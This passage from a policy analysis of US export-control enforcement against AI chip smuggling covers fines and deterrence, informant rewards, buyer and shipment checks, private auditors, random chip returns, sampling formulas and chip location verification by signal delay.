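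None of BIS's largest recent fines involved AI chips. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty for exporting chip design software and hardware to listed Chinese parties. Kessler also cites $36 million in penalties in a case about Bosch microelectronics and automotive software. These companies have assets within reach of American courts and a business to protect, so BIS could negotiate a settlement and expect to be paid.

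Officials often cite total fines as evidence that enforcement has become tougher. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large cases account for much of this. Cadence alone paid 88% of the $108 million in administrative penalties for fiscal 2025, leaving an average of about $250,000 for each of the other 52 cases. Kessler told Congress in July that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's, but the Applied Materials settlement alone was large enough to double them.

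Comparing with 2024 also makes the rise in penalties look larger. BIS imposed only $10 million in administrative penalties that year and $108 million in 2025. It calls the Applied Materials fine the second largest of its kind, and both annual totals are too small to include the largest, which must therefore date from before 2024. The number of indictments is a steadier measure, because one big company cannot dominate it. It rose by 45%, from 112 to 162.

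### When a fine is large enough to deter

According to Peters, the maximum fine under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls, is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million, for shipping $126 million worth of equipment.

Two reported resale deals show what a smuggler stands to gain. In one, a seller bought servers for $180 million and sold them for $230 million, a markup of 28%. In the other, $50 million worth of servers sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%. Suppose that the smuggler cares only about money, keeps the profit even if caught, and pays a fine of twice the purchase price. The deal stops being worthwhile when

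chance of a fine × 2 × purchase price > profit.

For the two deals this gives

$50 million / (2 × $180 million) ≈ 14%

$53 million / (2 × $50 million) = 53%.

To remove the gain, the government would therefore have to fine about one in seven deals of the first kind and more than half of the second kind. These shares depend on what counts as the value of the transaction and on how much of the fines the government collects.

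| What a caught smuggler loses | 28% markup | 106% markup |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the purchase price | 14% | 53% |
| Twice the purchase price, and the profit | 12% | 35% |
| Twice the resale price | 11% | 26% |
| Half of a fine of twice the purchase price | 28% | Over 100% |

If the government can collect only half of the fine, the second deal is profitable even for a smuggler who is certain to be caught. A shell company that has emptied its accounts pays nothing, so no detection rate is high enough for the fine to deter it.

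The actual odds of a full fine are probably below most of these thresholds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 25% of smuggling comes to light, but this includes smuggling that newspapers report and that never leads to a case. If half of the deals that come to light ended in a full fine, the chance of one would be 12.5%. That is slightly too low to remove the gain from the first deal and about a quarter of the chance needed to remove it from the second.

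The threat of prison makes smuggling less attractive to people whom American police can arrest. The Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years, and few people would accept a serious risk of that for a 28% markup. But a broker in Shenzhen who never travels has little to fear from an American court, and the organisers may be able to replace the person who signs for the servers elsewhere.

Peters argues that the fines are too low and contrasts them with those for illegal arms exports, which run to about $1.2 million per transaction. The fixed amount hardly matters for AI servers, because a fine of twice the shipment's value already exceeds $1.2 million once the shipment is worth more than $600,000, about the price of two eight-chip servers. Raising the multiple from two to four would have more effect, because it would halve the thresholds in the first row to 7% and 27%, but it would not affect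 a company with no assets.

Large fines work best against established sellers, which can't easily disappear. A server builder that earns 10% on a sale would lose money on average if it had more than a 5% chance of being fined twice the sale's value. But it is hard to prove that such a company had the "knowledge" that makes it liable, so better evidence of what sellers knew could deter more smuggling than a higher maximum fine.

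### Raising the chance of punishment

Hiring more agents is the most direct way to raise the odds of catching violators. Kessler told Congress that his unit had more cases and leads than it could handle, so new investigators would have cases to work on. The 313 agents and support specialists Roll Call counted would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that additional agents would pay for themselves through fines. On average, enforcement already pays for itself. Peters reports that the unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But a third of that was $95 million from Cadence, and doubling the number of agents will not double the number of cases that large. Revenue is also a poor goal for chip enforcement. An agency trying to maximise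 it would investigate rich equipment makers and leave shell companies alone, even when the shell companies move more AI chips.

Better data systems would help the existing staff choose which leads to follow. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's difficulties on outdated technology as well as a small budget. They propose an online platform where companies would upload export documents and software would compare the parties, quantities and destinations. Grunewald and Fist recommend that BIS also use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. Without such notices, the software would have little data on chips that a reseller abroad has sold. Inspectors could also compare the notices with the chips a buyer still has. For example, a Thai company that received thousands of servers and reported no resales should be able to show an inspector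 all of them.

Informants can supply evidence that isn't in any database. Several people must have known about the alleged dummy servers, including those who repacked the real ones and those who supplied the false leases. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward such people, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, does. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to. It has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion.

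The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in April 2025, would create a reward programme for reporting export violations. The rewards could be large enough to persuade people to come forward. If they followed the SEC's percentages, an informant would receive between $32 million and $96 million from a maximum fine on $160 million worth of chips. Rewards could also make conspirators distrust one another, which may deter some schemes.

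But a reward that depends on the fine would give nothing to someone who exposes a penniless shell company, even though the information might stop a large shipment. Congress could solve this by letting BIS pay a fixed amount for tips that lead to a seizure. It would also have to fund staff to read the tips, since BIS already has more leads than it can pursue. To get around this staff shortage, Grunewald and Fist suggest letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Such lawsuits would probably work best against American companies, whose records a court can demand.

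Agents could also hide location trackers in suspicious shipments. A tracker that transmits from a Chinese city would provide evidence of the final destination, which most paper trails lack. Trackers are better for proving a case than for finding new ones, because agents must already suspect a shipment and be able to get to it before it leaves. Smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes, as Company-1's logistics firm allegedly did, might find a tracker in the packaging, and one inside the server takes longer to install.

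### Help from Malaysia and Singapore

Partner governments have powers that BIS would lack at any budget. Their police can enter a warehouse without an invitation, seize goods in transit, and obtain local bank records without waiting for an American court. Singapore's server fraud case and Malaysia's seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport both relied on such local powers.

BIS's annual report describes trade agreements that oblige several countries to align with American export controls and to cooperate on enforcing them. The effect of these agreements will depend on how local agencies carry them out. Malaysia and Singapore both want to attract data centres, and neither has much reason to treat every Chinese-linked customer as a suspect. But the United States now requires licences for advanced chips bound for either country, which gives both a reason to avoid becoming known as smuggling routes.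 That pressure would be more useful if governments that catch smugglers could expect easier licensing in return, because they gain little from cooperating if the restrictions stay the same whatever they do.

A few more American officers in the region could make these arrangements work better. Foreign police are more likely to act on a specific warehouse address than on a general warning, and an officer at the local embassy can give them the address within hours.

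### What more money would not fix

Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close BIS's resource gap. Political leaders also may not want the rules enforced when doing so interferes with trade talks with China.

In July 2026 members of both parties criticised Kessler because BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months. Legis1, a political news platform, connects the freeze to a trade agreement with Beijing, under which the United States suspended a related rule until 9 November 2026. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies two weeks after that date. A shortage of agents is unlikely to explain a complete stop, since BIS added 142 entities in 2025 with a smaller budget, but the timing doesn't prove that diplomacy delayed the listing.

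Legis1 also reports that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, pressed Kessler about guidance from 31 May 2026 that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. If it did, catching the middlemen would raise the price of smuggled hardware but leave the companies using it unpunished.

Megaspeed may be another example. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that the company's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given permission. If so, the department allowed sales to a group of companies that its own agents had investigated, and hiring more agents would not have prevented those sales.

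Weak political will has not stopped criminal enforcement. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants in March 2026, during the listing freeze, and the California arrest came that autumn. This suggests that the freeze affected decisions by political appointees more than the work of investigators, who can keep building cases during trade talks. Extra funding would still help investigators, but Congress could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a deadline for BIS to decide whether to list a company once BIS agents have found serious signs of diversion.

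## Checking buyers, shipments and data centres

Sellers and inspectors can look for diversion before a sale, while the chips travel, or after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald compared checks that BIS could introduce within about a year and rated each one using their own judgement rather than test results. A check with "high" effectiveness would be hard for even a well-resourced buyer with state links to evade. A sophisticated smuggler could evade a "medium" check, and a smuggler with moderate resources could evade a "low" check used on its own. "Invasive" checks give inspectors access to the building or to confidential business information.

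| Check | Who can perform it | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer check | Seller or private auditor | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of the seller's checks | Private auditor, with BIS review | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparison of the order with the buyer's business | Private auditor | Low | Not invasive |
| Document tracing | Seller, private auditor or BIS | Low | Not invasive |
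| On-site inspection | BIS or private auditor | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | BIS or private auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Guided video walkthrough | BIS or private auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | BIS, possibly with private auditors | High | Relatively invasive |
| Audit of rented computing power | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |

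The private auditors would need accreditation from BIS, and no accreditation system existed in September 2026.

### Before the sale

In a know-your-customer check, a seller investigates who the buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for. Exporters already make such checks, but mostly by collecting the buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also look the company up in the local business register. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns exporters about common diversion schemes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*, it recommends checking the customer's incorporation date, ownership and data centre capabilities.

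The buyer supplies much of this information. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that an end-use certificate, in which the buyer states what it will do with the goods, is only the buyer's own word. A buyer who plans to divert the chips will sign it anyway.

Chip companies say they have tightened their procedures. EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion* reports that they now forbid customers to resell chips, adjust their end-use certificates to the risk of the sale, and regularly audit distributors' sales data. However, *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (Huneke, Rademacher and Williams, 2025) discusses a Senate inquiry that found some large chipmakers did not routinely audit their distributors. The two accounts could be true of different companies. Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) add that AI chip companies usually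 lack defence companies' long experience with sensitive exports.

For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough check. The seller would collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, beneficial owners, directors and major shareholders, along with the intended use and the address of the data centre. It would then check the names against the US government's restricted-party lists, using commercial software that also searches corporate filings for hidden links. Finally, it would file a form with BIS confirming that it had verified the ownership and resolved any red flags.

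This software is only as reliable as its data. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024), a CSIS report, describes how a careful smuggler can evade it by having a shell company do some legitimate business to build up a normal record, or by activating a "shelf" company registered years earlier and left dormant. Harithas rates the chance of evading detection this way as medium to high. He also notes that smugglers can buy from small resellers in developing countries, which usually can't afford the software.

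A smuggler can also split a large purchase among several suppliers so that no single order looks suspicious. No seller can detect this alone, because each sees only its own orders. BIS could add the orders up if every seller filed its form on a central platform, which is probably the best argument for having one.

An ownership search on Megaspeed would have been useful because the company began as part of a Chinese gaming business. But a search on Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, might have found nothing wrong if Bloomberg is right that it was a Thai firm linked to a national AI initiative.

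The seller or an auditor can also check whether the order fits the buyer's business. Harithas gives the example of a steel mill that orders advanced AI chips. The buyer declares its line of business and planned workloads, and an auditor with local knowledge compares them with registry filings and annual reports. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose stated business requires many chips. A front company that claims to be a cloud provider, for example, can justify almost any order.

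Someone also has to verify that sellers do these checks properly. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, sellers would upload a report on each large customer from an auditor or an accredited software platform. BIS's software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records to find large customers with no report, and BIS staff would review the high-risk cases. This would catch a seller that skipped the checks, but not necessarily one that did them and believed a forged document.

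The first CNAS paper suggested a licence for high-volume exports, which BIS would normally grant if the seller met conditions such as visiting the buyer's site or having staff in the United States approve the sale. The second condition would have taken the decision on Company-1 away from Steven Chang's office in Taiwan, but his alleged partner Wally Liaw, who sat on Super Micro's board, might still have been able to influence it.

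### In transit

Document tracing follows a random sample of chips through the paperwork. The auditor first compares the licence, purchase order, invoice, end-user statement and export filing to see whether they name the same parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then checks them against the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the receiving warehouse's records. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading, which should keep the cost down.

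Avellar and Grunewald still rate document tracing low, because smugglers can forge documents and an auditor would often need a foreign government's help to see the records of an independent reseller abroad. They recommend using it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Document tracing would miss most schemes that involve a foreign middleman.

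Harithas wants to control who may handle the chips at all. He argues that once smuggled goods enter a chain of transit countries, untangling their route becomes impractical, so most of the effort should come before they leave the port of origin. His proposal has three parts:

- **Certified distributors.** Distributors, resellers and logistics companies would attend a workshop on the export rules and on spotting shell companies, pass an assessment, and take a refresher at least once a year. BIS could revoke the certificate of a seller that neglected its customer checks.
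- **Approved carriers.** The buyer would have to name an approved logistics company at the time of sale, or the seller would cancel the order. To win approval, a carrier would need a good five-year record, background checks on its staff, sound finances and secure routes, preferably direct ones.
- **Digital waybills.** Each shipment would carry a scannable code linked to an authenticated record of its contents, quantity, value, origin and destination. Customs officers would sign the record at each checkpoint.

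Every month, carriers would tell BIS about shipments that had not arrived within two to four weeks. BIS could then spot-check the sellers.

Harithas keeps the government's costs modest. He proposes workshops, analytical software for customs agencies, and regional units with two to four American specialists alongside local customs officers. Distributors would receive a small share of the fee for each waybill, and carriers that submitted to BIS audits would get faster customs clearance. But a smuggler who bribed someone at an approved carrier would also benefit from the faster clearance.

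Certification would probably help most with small resellers that break the rules by accident, and Harithas designed it partly for them. It would do less to stop sellers whose managers take part in the smuggling.

A more serious problem is that the waybill could miss servers diverted after delivery. Company-1 allegedly received its servers, so the carrier would have reported a successful delivery. A different logistics company then allegedly repacked them for China. Harithas's system would need to cover every later shipment too, but a smuggler who relabels a server as "computer components" has no reason to request a waybill. A customs officer would have to open the box to discover that it needed one.

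The proposal would be more useful against thefts and diversions on the first leg. It might also have drawn attention to Alan Hao Hsu's shipments, which went from the United States to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Harithas himself argues in CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* that chip controls can at best raise China's costs in the short run, and that enforcement should focus more on chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to smuggle.

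### After delivery

On-site inspection is the most direct way to find out whether a buyer still has its chips. Before the visit, the buyer sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors count the machines, check the serial numbers of a random sample, take photographs with the time and location embedded, and file a report. Avellar and Grunewald recommend saving these visits for high-risk exports because they take a lot of labour.

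Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS's licensing and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not what it has now, and its general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. BIS already requires data centres in its "validated end user" programme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and it could extend this rule to others.

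BIS follows up unevenly even on exports it knows about. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) reports that the audit found BIS was not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. This gap matters for H200s, which BIS can now license for Chinese buyers on certain conditions.

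Video can replace some visits. In one version, the company installs fixed cameras, each within view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. A cryptographic certificate in the camera proves which device is sending the video. Inspectors then connect over an encrypted link and ask staff to do something unscripted, to guard against recordings and AI-generated video. Laser scanners could add a separate record of movement around the machines.

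Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the inspector gives directions. The inspector might ask the employee to open a particular server, show its serial number and hold up a code. Both kinds of video cost less than a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald rate both medium. The guided version seems better at exposing empty machines, because the inspector can ask to see inside them. Neither shows what happens in buildings the company hasn't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it focused on inspecting facilities.

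In a random return request, BIS picks a serial number and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check its identity, look for tampering and send it back. If the chip arrives late or not at all, BIS investigates.

Requests to return chips for inspection should cause little disruption. The CNAS paper estimated that inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year would be enough to detect large-scale smuggling, and assumed that about 100 of those 2,000 would need replacing anyway because of hardware faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a later study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s that found a much lower replacement rate, about nine in 2,000, but even at that rate one extra swap would add little.

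The deadline is the weak point, because a flight from southern China to Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours, and someone could carry a chip there and post it from the right address. The CNAS paper assumed that getting a chip out of China in time would be very difficult or carry a high risk of detection. Retrieving a chip would be easiest for a Chinese company that had smuggled chips for its own use. A broker who had sold them to several buyers would have to persuade one of them to shut down a server and give a chip back. Requesting many chips at once would make this harder. If 37% of a company's chips were in China and BIS requested 59, the company would have to retrieve about 22 of them within two days.

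Data centres that rent out their chips need a further check, because the chips can stay in place while a restricted company uses them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers report each customer's use twice a year, based on allocation logs and bills. They calculate use by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time and the share of capacity used. The November 2026 rule instead limits the computing power Chinese companies can access, so an auditor could start by counting the chips available to them. A customer that splits its work among several providers could still hide its total use unless the providers share data.

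### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose that a share f of a company's chips is missing and an inspector picks chips at random from the sales records. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is still there. The probability of finding at least one missing chip in n picks is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% are missing, 59 picks give

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%.

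Bloomberg's figures put the share of Megaspeed's imported chips missing from Nvidia's catalogue at 37%. If those chips really are gone, seven picks give

1 − 0.63^7 ≈ 96%.

| Share missing | Picks needed for at least a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 37% | 7 |

The 20% row is close to the minimum share of Company-1's servers that prosecutors say reached China. The number of picks needed hardly depends on how many chips the company bought, so seven are enough for either 10,000 chips or 136,000.

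The inspector must pick from a list of the chips the company should have, not from the machines the company chooses to show. If Megaspeed presented its remaining 86,000 chips and the inspector picked from those, the inspector would find nothing wrong even after checking a thousand. One missing chip is only a reason to investigate, since it could be in a repair shop.

To sample chips across many companies, BIS would need a registry listing each exported chip's serial number and owner. The CNAS paper proposed one in 2023, with owners required to report when they resell, lose or destroy a chip. An owner could falsely report a smuggled chip as destroyed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists checking that obsolete chips have gone out of use as one of the problems without a purely technical solution. BIS could compare reported losses with normal failure rates.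 If a company reported 10% of its new chips destroyed in a year, BIS would have reason to question it, because the study Avellar and Grunewald cite found that fewer than 1% needed replacing.

The CNAS paper worked out how many inspections a worldwide programme would need. With 1 million exported chips, 10,000 missing chips are 1% of the total, and a 90% chance of finding at least one takes

ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 229 inspections.

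Repeating this every six months means about 460 inspections a year. If the number of exported chips grows to 10 million, the same 10,000 missing chips are 0.1% of the total, so the programme needs about ten times as many inspections.

The cost of inspections is mostly fixed. The paper budgets $10.8 million a year for staff in 30 offices, equipment and replacement chips, plus $200 per inspection. That comes to about $10.9 million for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. It puts the cost of a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year at $10–12 million, but inspecting that many would cost about $16.8 million at the same rates.

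A registry could also measure the missing share directly, which none of the smuggling estimates can do. Suppose it covered 10 million exported chips, and 466,000 of them, Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025, had gone to China. Inspectors checking a random sample of 1,000 would expect to find about 47 missing. That would give a 90% interval of roughly 360,000 to 580,000 chips, compared with Epoch's 211,000 to 1,086,000. The result would depend on getting old sales into the registry, because owners are unlikely to voluntarily register chips they have already smuggled.

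### When the server is a dummy

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly tried to prevent this by staging thousands of non-working servers and moving the original serial-number stickers onto them. An inspector who picked a serial number at random would have found a server with that number on it. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

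If an inspector recognises a replacement with probability d, the chance of finding a gap falls to

1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

Suppose that 37% of the chips have been replaced with dummies and the inspector recognises only one dummy in ten. Seven picks then give a 23% chance of discovering that chips are missing, compared with 96% if the inspector recognises every dummy. Reaching 95% takes 80 picks. If the inspector can't recognise the dummies at all, more picks don't help. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for on-site inspection therefore makes sense only if inspectors do more than read labels.

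Inspectors can detect a replica without working chips by turning the server on and trying to run a test program. If the machine is real, they can compare its speed and memory with its specifications. This is harder in a warehouse, where the servers may still be in boxes and the building may not have enough power. Inspectors there could pick a few boxes at random and have them opened and tested at a nearby data centre.

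A working server could still contain the wrong chips. Attestation checks each chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it. The inspector sends a new random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Moving a sticker to another chip doesn't affect this check, because the key stays in the original chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick screening and attestation to confirm the result.

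A smuggler might rig a dummy to forward the inspector's number to the real chip in China and return that chip's answer. Inspectors can make this much harder by disconnecting the server from outside networks during the test and using their own equipment. They could also time the answer, as location verification by signal delay does.

Unannounced visits would give smugglers less time to prepare. Officers who arrived unannounced at Company-1's warehouse might have found the dummies still unlabelled, or no servers at all. But American officers abroad generally need the company's consent or the local government's help to enter a building, and asking for either can alert the company. BIS could make consent to surprise visits a condition of the licence and treat a refusal as a reason to stop further sales.

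### Private auditors and who pays them

BIS has too few people to inspect data centres routinely. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald's summary of a working paper written with Onni Aarne, reports that the agency has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Aarne propose that importers of AI chips hire private auditors to do these inspections. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their inspection plans, and the auditors would report suspected violations to BIS. Accounting firms, industrial inspection companies such as SGS, and new specialists could apply for accreditation. BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or let buyers that hire an auditor import chips without a licence.

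Grunewald and Aarne estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, assuming auditors visit larger sites more often. The programme would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that includes opening and testing servers, especially if the auditor has to fly there. Even at five times that price, the programme would cost only 0.025% of the chips' purchase price a year. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run it.

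The main problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. Honest importers want an inexpensive audit and smugglers want one that finds nothing, so an auditor known for testing servers thoroughly could lose clients to one that only counts boxes. BIS could penalise an auditor for failing to carry out its approved plan, but an auditor can follow every step of a plan without looking hard. The Super Micro indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor to inspect Company-1.

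Importers could still pay for the audits without choosing the auditors. BIS could assign auditors at random and collect the fees in a common fund, so that an auditor's income wouldn't depend on pleasing any one client. It could also change the auditor at each site every year or two. Auditors would then compete less on price, but the audits are cheap enough that this hardly matters.

BIS should also reinspect some of the sites itself. If it rechecked a random 5% of audits, an auditor who falsely approved 20 sites would face a 64% chance that at least one would be rechecked. At Grunewald and Aarne's inspection rate, this would take 42 return visits a year per million chips. For 10 million chips it would take 420, nearly a quarter of the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025.

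Bribery would still be a danger. Audit fees for a million chips would total about $2.5 million a year, while one reported server deal made a profit of $50 million, so a smuggler could offer an auditor more than the job pays. An auditor is more likely to refuse a bribe if it has other business to lose. Large inspection and accounting firms would therefore be a better choice than new specialists, even if the specialists are cheaper. BIS could require smaller firms to post a bond that they would forfeit for a false report.

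## Verifying a chip's location by signal delay

A chip that is running and online can help prove where it is without anyone visiting the data centre. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the sender. Most proposals for location verification (confirming where a chip is after its sale) rely on this delay. In July 2024 the research agenda *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed the location of AI hardware among its open questions. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia was telling some cloud companies abroad that they must run software that reports where their chips are.

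GPS is far more precise than signal delay, but it is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a GPS receiver may not work inside a data centre and that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals. Methods that use nearby wifi routers or cell towers are also easy to spoof, and usually need an extra antenna. Signal delay locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but that is often enough to tell whether it is in Malaysia or China.

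### The exchange, step by step

The check is a timed version of attestation, the identity test that could also expose dummy servers.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own key and a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number (the challenge) and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
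4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only make a reply slower.

The number has to be new each time, or the owner could store the answer in advance on a computer next to the landmark. The signature rules out an answer from a different chip. Because the timer runs on the landmark, the owner gains nothing by setting the chip's clock wrong.

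Most AI chips can't communicate over the internet by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages along. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned working document with the same title as the IAPS study, warns that this processor must not be able to copy the chip's key. The working document draws on interviews with seven professors, most of whom work on network security or measurement.

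The landmark also has to authenticate itself. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that if a chip works out its position by timing replies from Google's servers, the owner of a private data centre can set up fake Google servers beside it. The chip would then measure a short delay wherever it was.

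### From time to distance

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × round-trip time / 2.

A reply after 8 ms therefore puts the chip within

200 × 8 / 2 = 800 km.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 20 ms. A chip whose reply arrives in 8 ms can't be in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China, though it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or part of Indonesia. The calculation still works if the outward and return trips take different routes, because together they must cover at least twice the distance.

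Real replies are slower than this minimum because cables don't run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip takes time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance.

IAPS works through two cases with measured delays. In the first, a Japanese company runs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 ms each way, so the chip can be at most 933 km from the landmark. That is more than twice the real distance of about 400 km, but it still excludes China. In the second, the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 ms each way, which raises the limit to 4,848 km, a radius that covers Japan and much of China. This delay is too long to confirm that the chip is still in Japan, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

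### Why a slow reply proves nothing

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the round-trip time "one-sided evidence". The server's operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow one could mean that the chip is far away, the connection is bad, or the operator is adding delay.

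Bad connections are common enough to limit this method. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At 356 ms, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location.

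No reply is just as inconclusive, since the chip may be broken, in storage, behind a firewall or in China. The check clears the chips that answer quickly, so that investigators can concentrate on the rest. This could have made a large difference in the Super Micro case. The dummy servers allegedly had the right serial-number stickers, but a replica has no key to sign a reply with. If Company-1 had been required to have its chips answer from Southeast Asia, the ones already in China would have failed the check from the start.

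### A limit or an estimate

The simple test only checks whether a chip is close enough to a landmark to rule out its being in China. More ambitious proposals estimate the chip's position by combining delays from several landmarks, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. The delay from each landmark defines a circle around it, and the chip should be where the circles overlap.

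To make the circles smaller, landmarks first measure the signal delays between one another. Their positions are known, so these delays show how far a signal usually travels in a given time on real networks. The working document proposes a curve that about 95% of these measurements fall under. The curve gives a smaller radius than the speed of light does, but about one measurement in 20 will fall outside it even if nobody cheats.

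Researchers have used this kind of method to locate computers to within about 100 km in Europe, with 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States, with 450. These results don't show how well it would work in Southeast Asia, which has different networks and most of the suspected smuggling routes.

For catching smugglers, a simple limit on the chip's distance, based on the speed of light, is usually better than an estimate of its position. An owner can shift the estimated position into another country by delaying some of the replies. Adding delay can only widen the limit, which makes the chip look more suspicious.

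### Choosing landmarks, check times and responses

The landmark has to be much closer to the chip than to China. The table gives approximate distances to the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan, and the longest round-trip time that would still rule out the chip being in either.

| Landmark in | Distance to China | Slowest useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms |
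| Taipei | 180 km | 1.8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

In the Tokyo example, the calculated limit was about 2.3 times the real distance. If that ratio also held around Singapore, a landmark there could clear chips up to about 870 km away. That range includes Kuala Lumpur and the data centres in Johor but not Bangkok, which would need its own landmark. IAPS thinks several landmarks would be enough for each region far from China and Russia, such as South America or Australia, and that several dozen would cover the world.

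Verifying a chip's location is much harder in Hanoi and Taipei. A chip that took 2 ms to sign would fail there even with a landmark in the same building, so adding landmarks wouldn't be enough. For sites near borders, the working document suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS but require the owner to install an antenna. Inspectors could also visit these sites.

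Frequent checks are practical because the messages are tiny. Sending 20 challenges a day to each of 1 million chips comes to about 230 a second across the network. Daily checks would show within a day that a server had stopped answering, whereas monthly checks could give a smuggler weeks to move and sell it. The working document recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days, because ordinary network changes can also produce a suspicious reading.

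The hardest choice is what to do when chips fail to respond. If 1% of 1 million chips fail to respond for ordinary reasons, that is 10,000 chips, more than five times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. But ordinary faults should be scattered across many owners, while a diverted shipment would leave one customer with thousands of unresponsive chips. It would make sense to set a deadline for new chips to first respond, ask the owner to explain any large group that misses it, and inspect if the explanation is poor. The seller could hold back further deliveries in the meantime.

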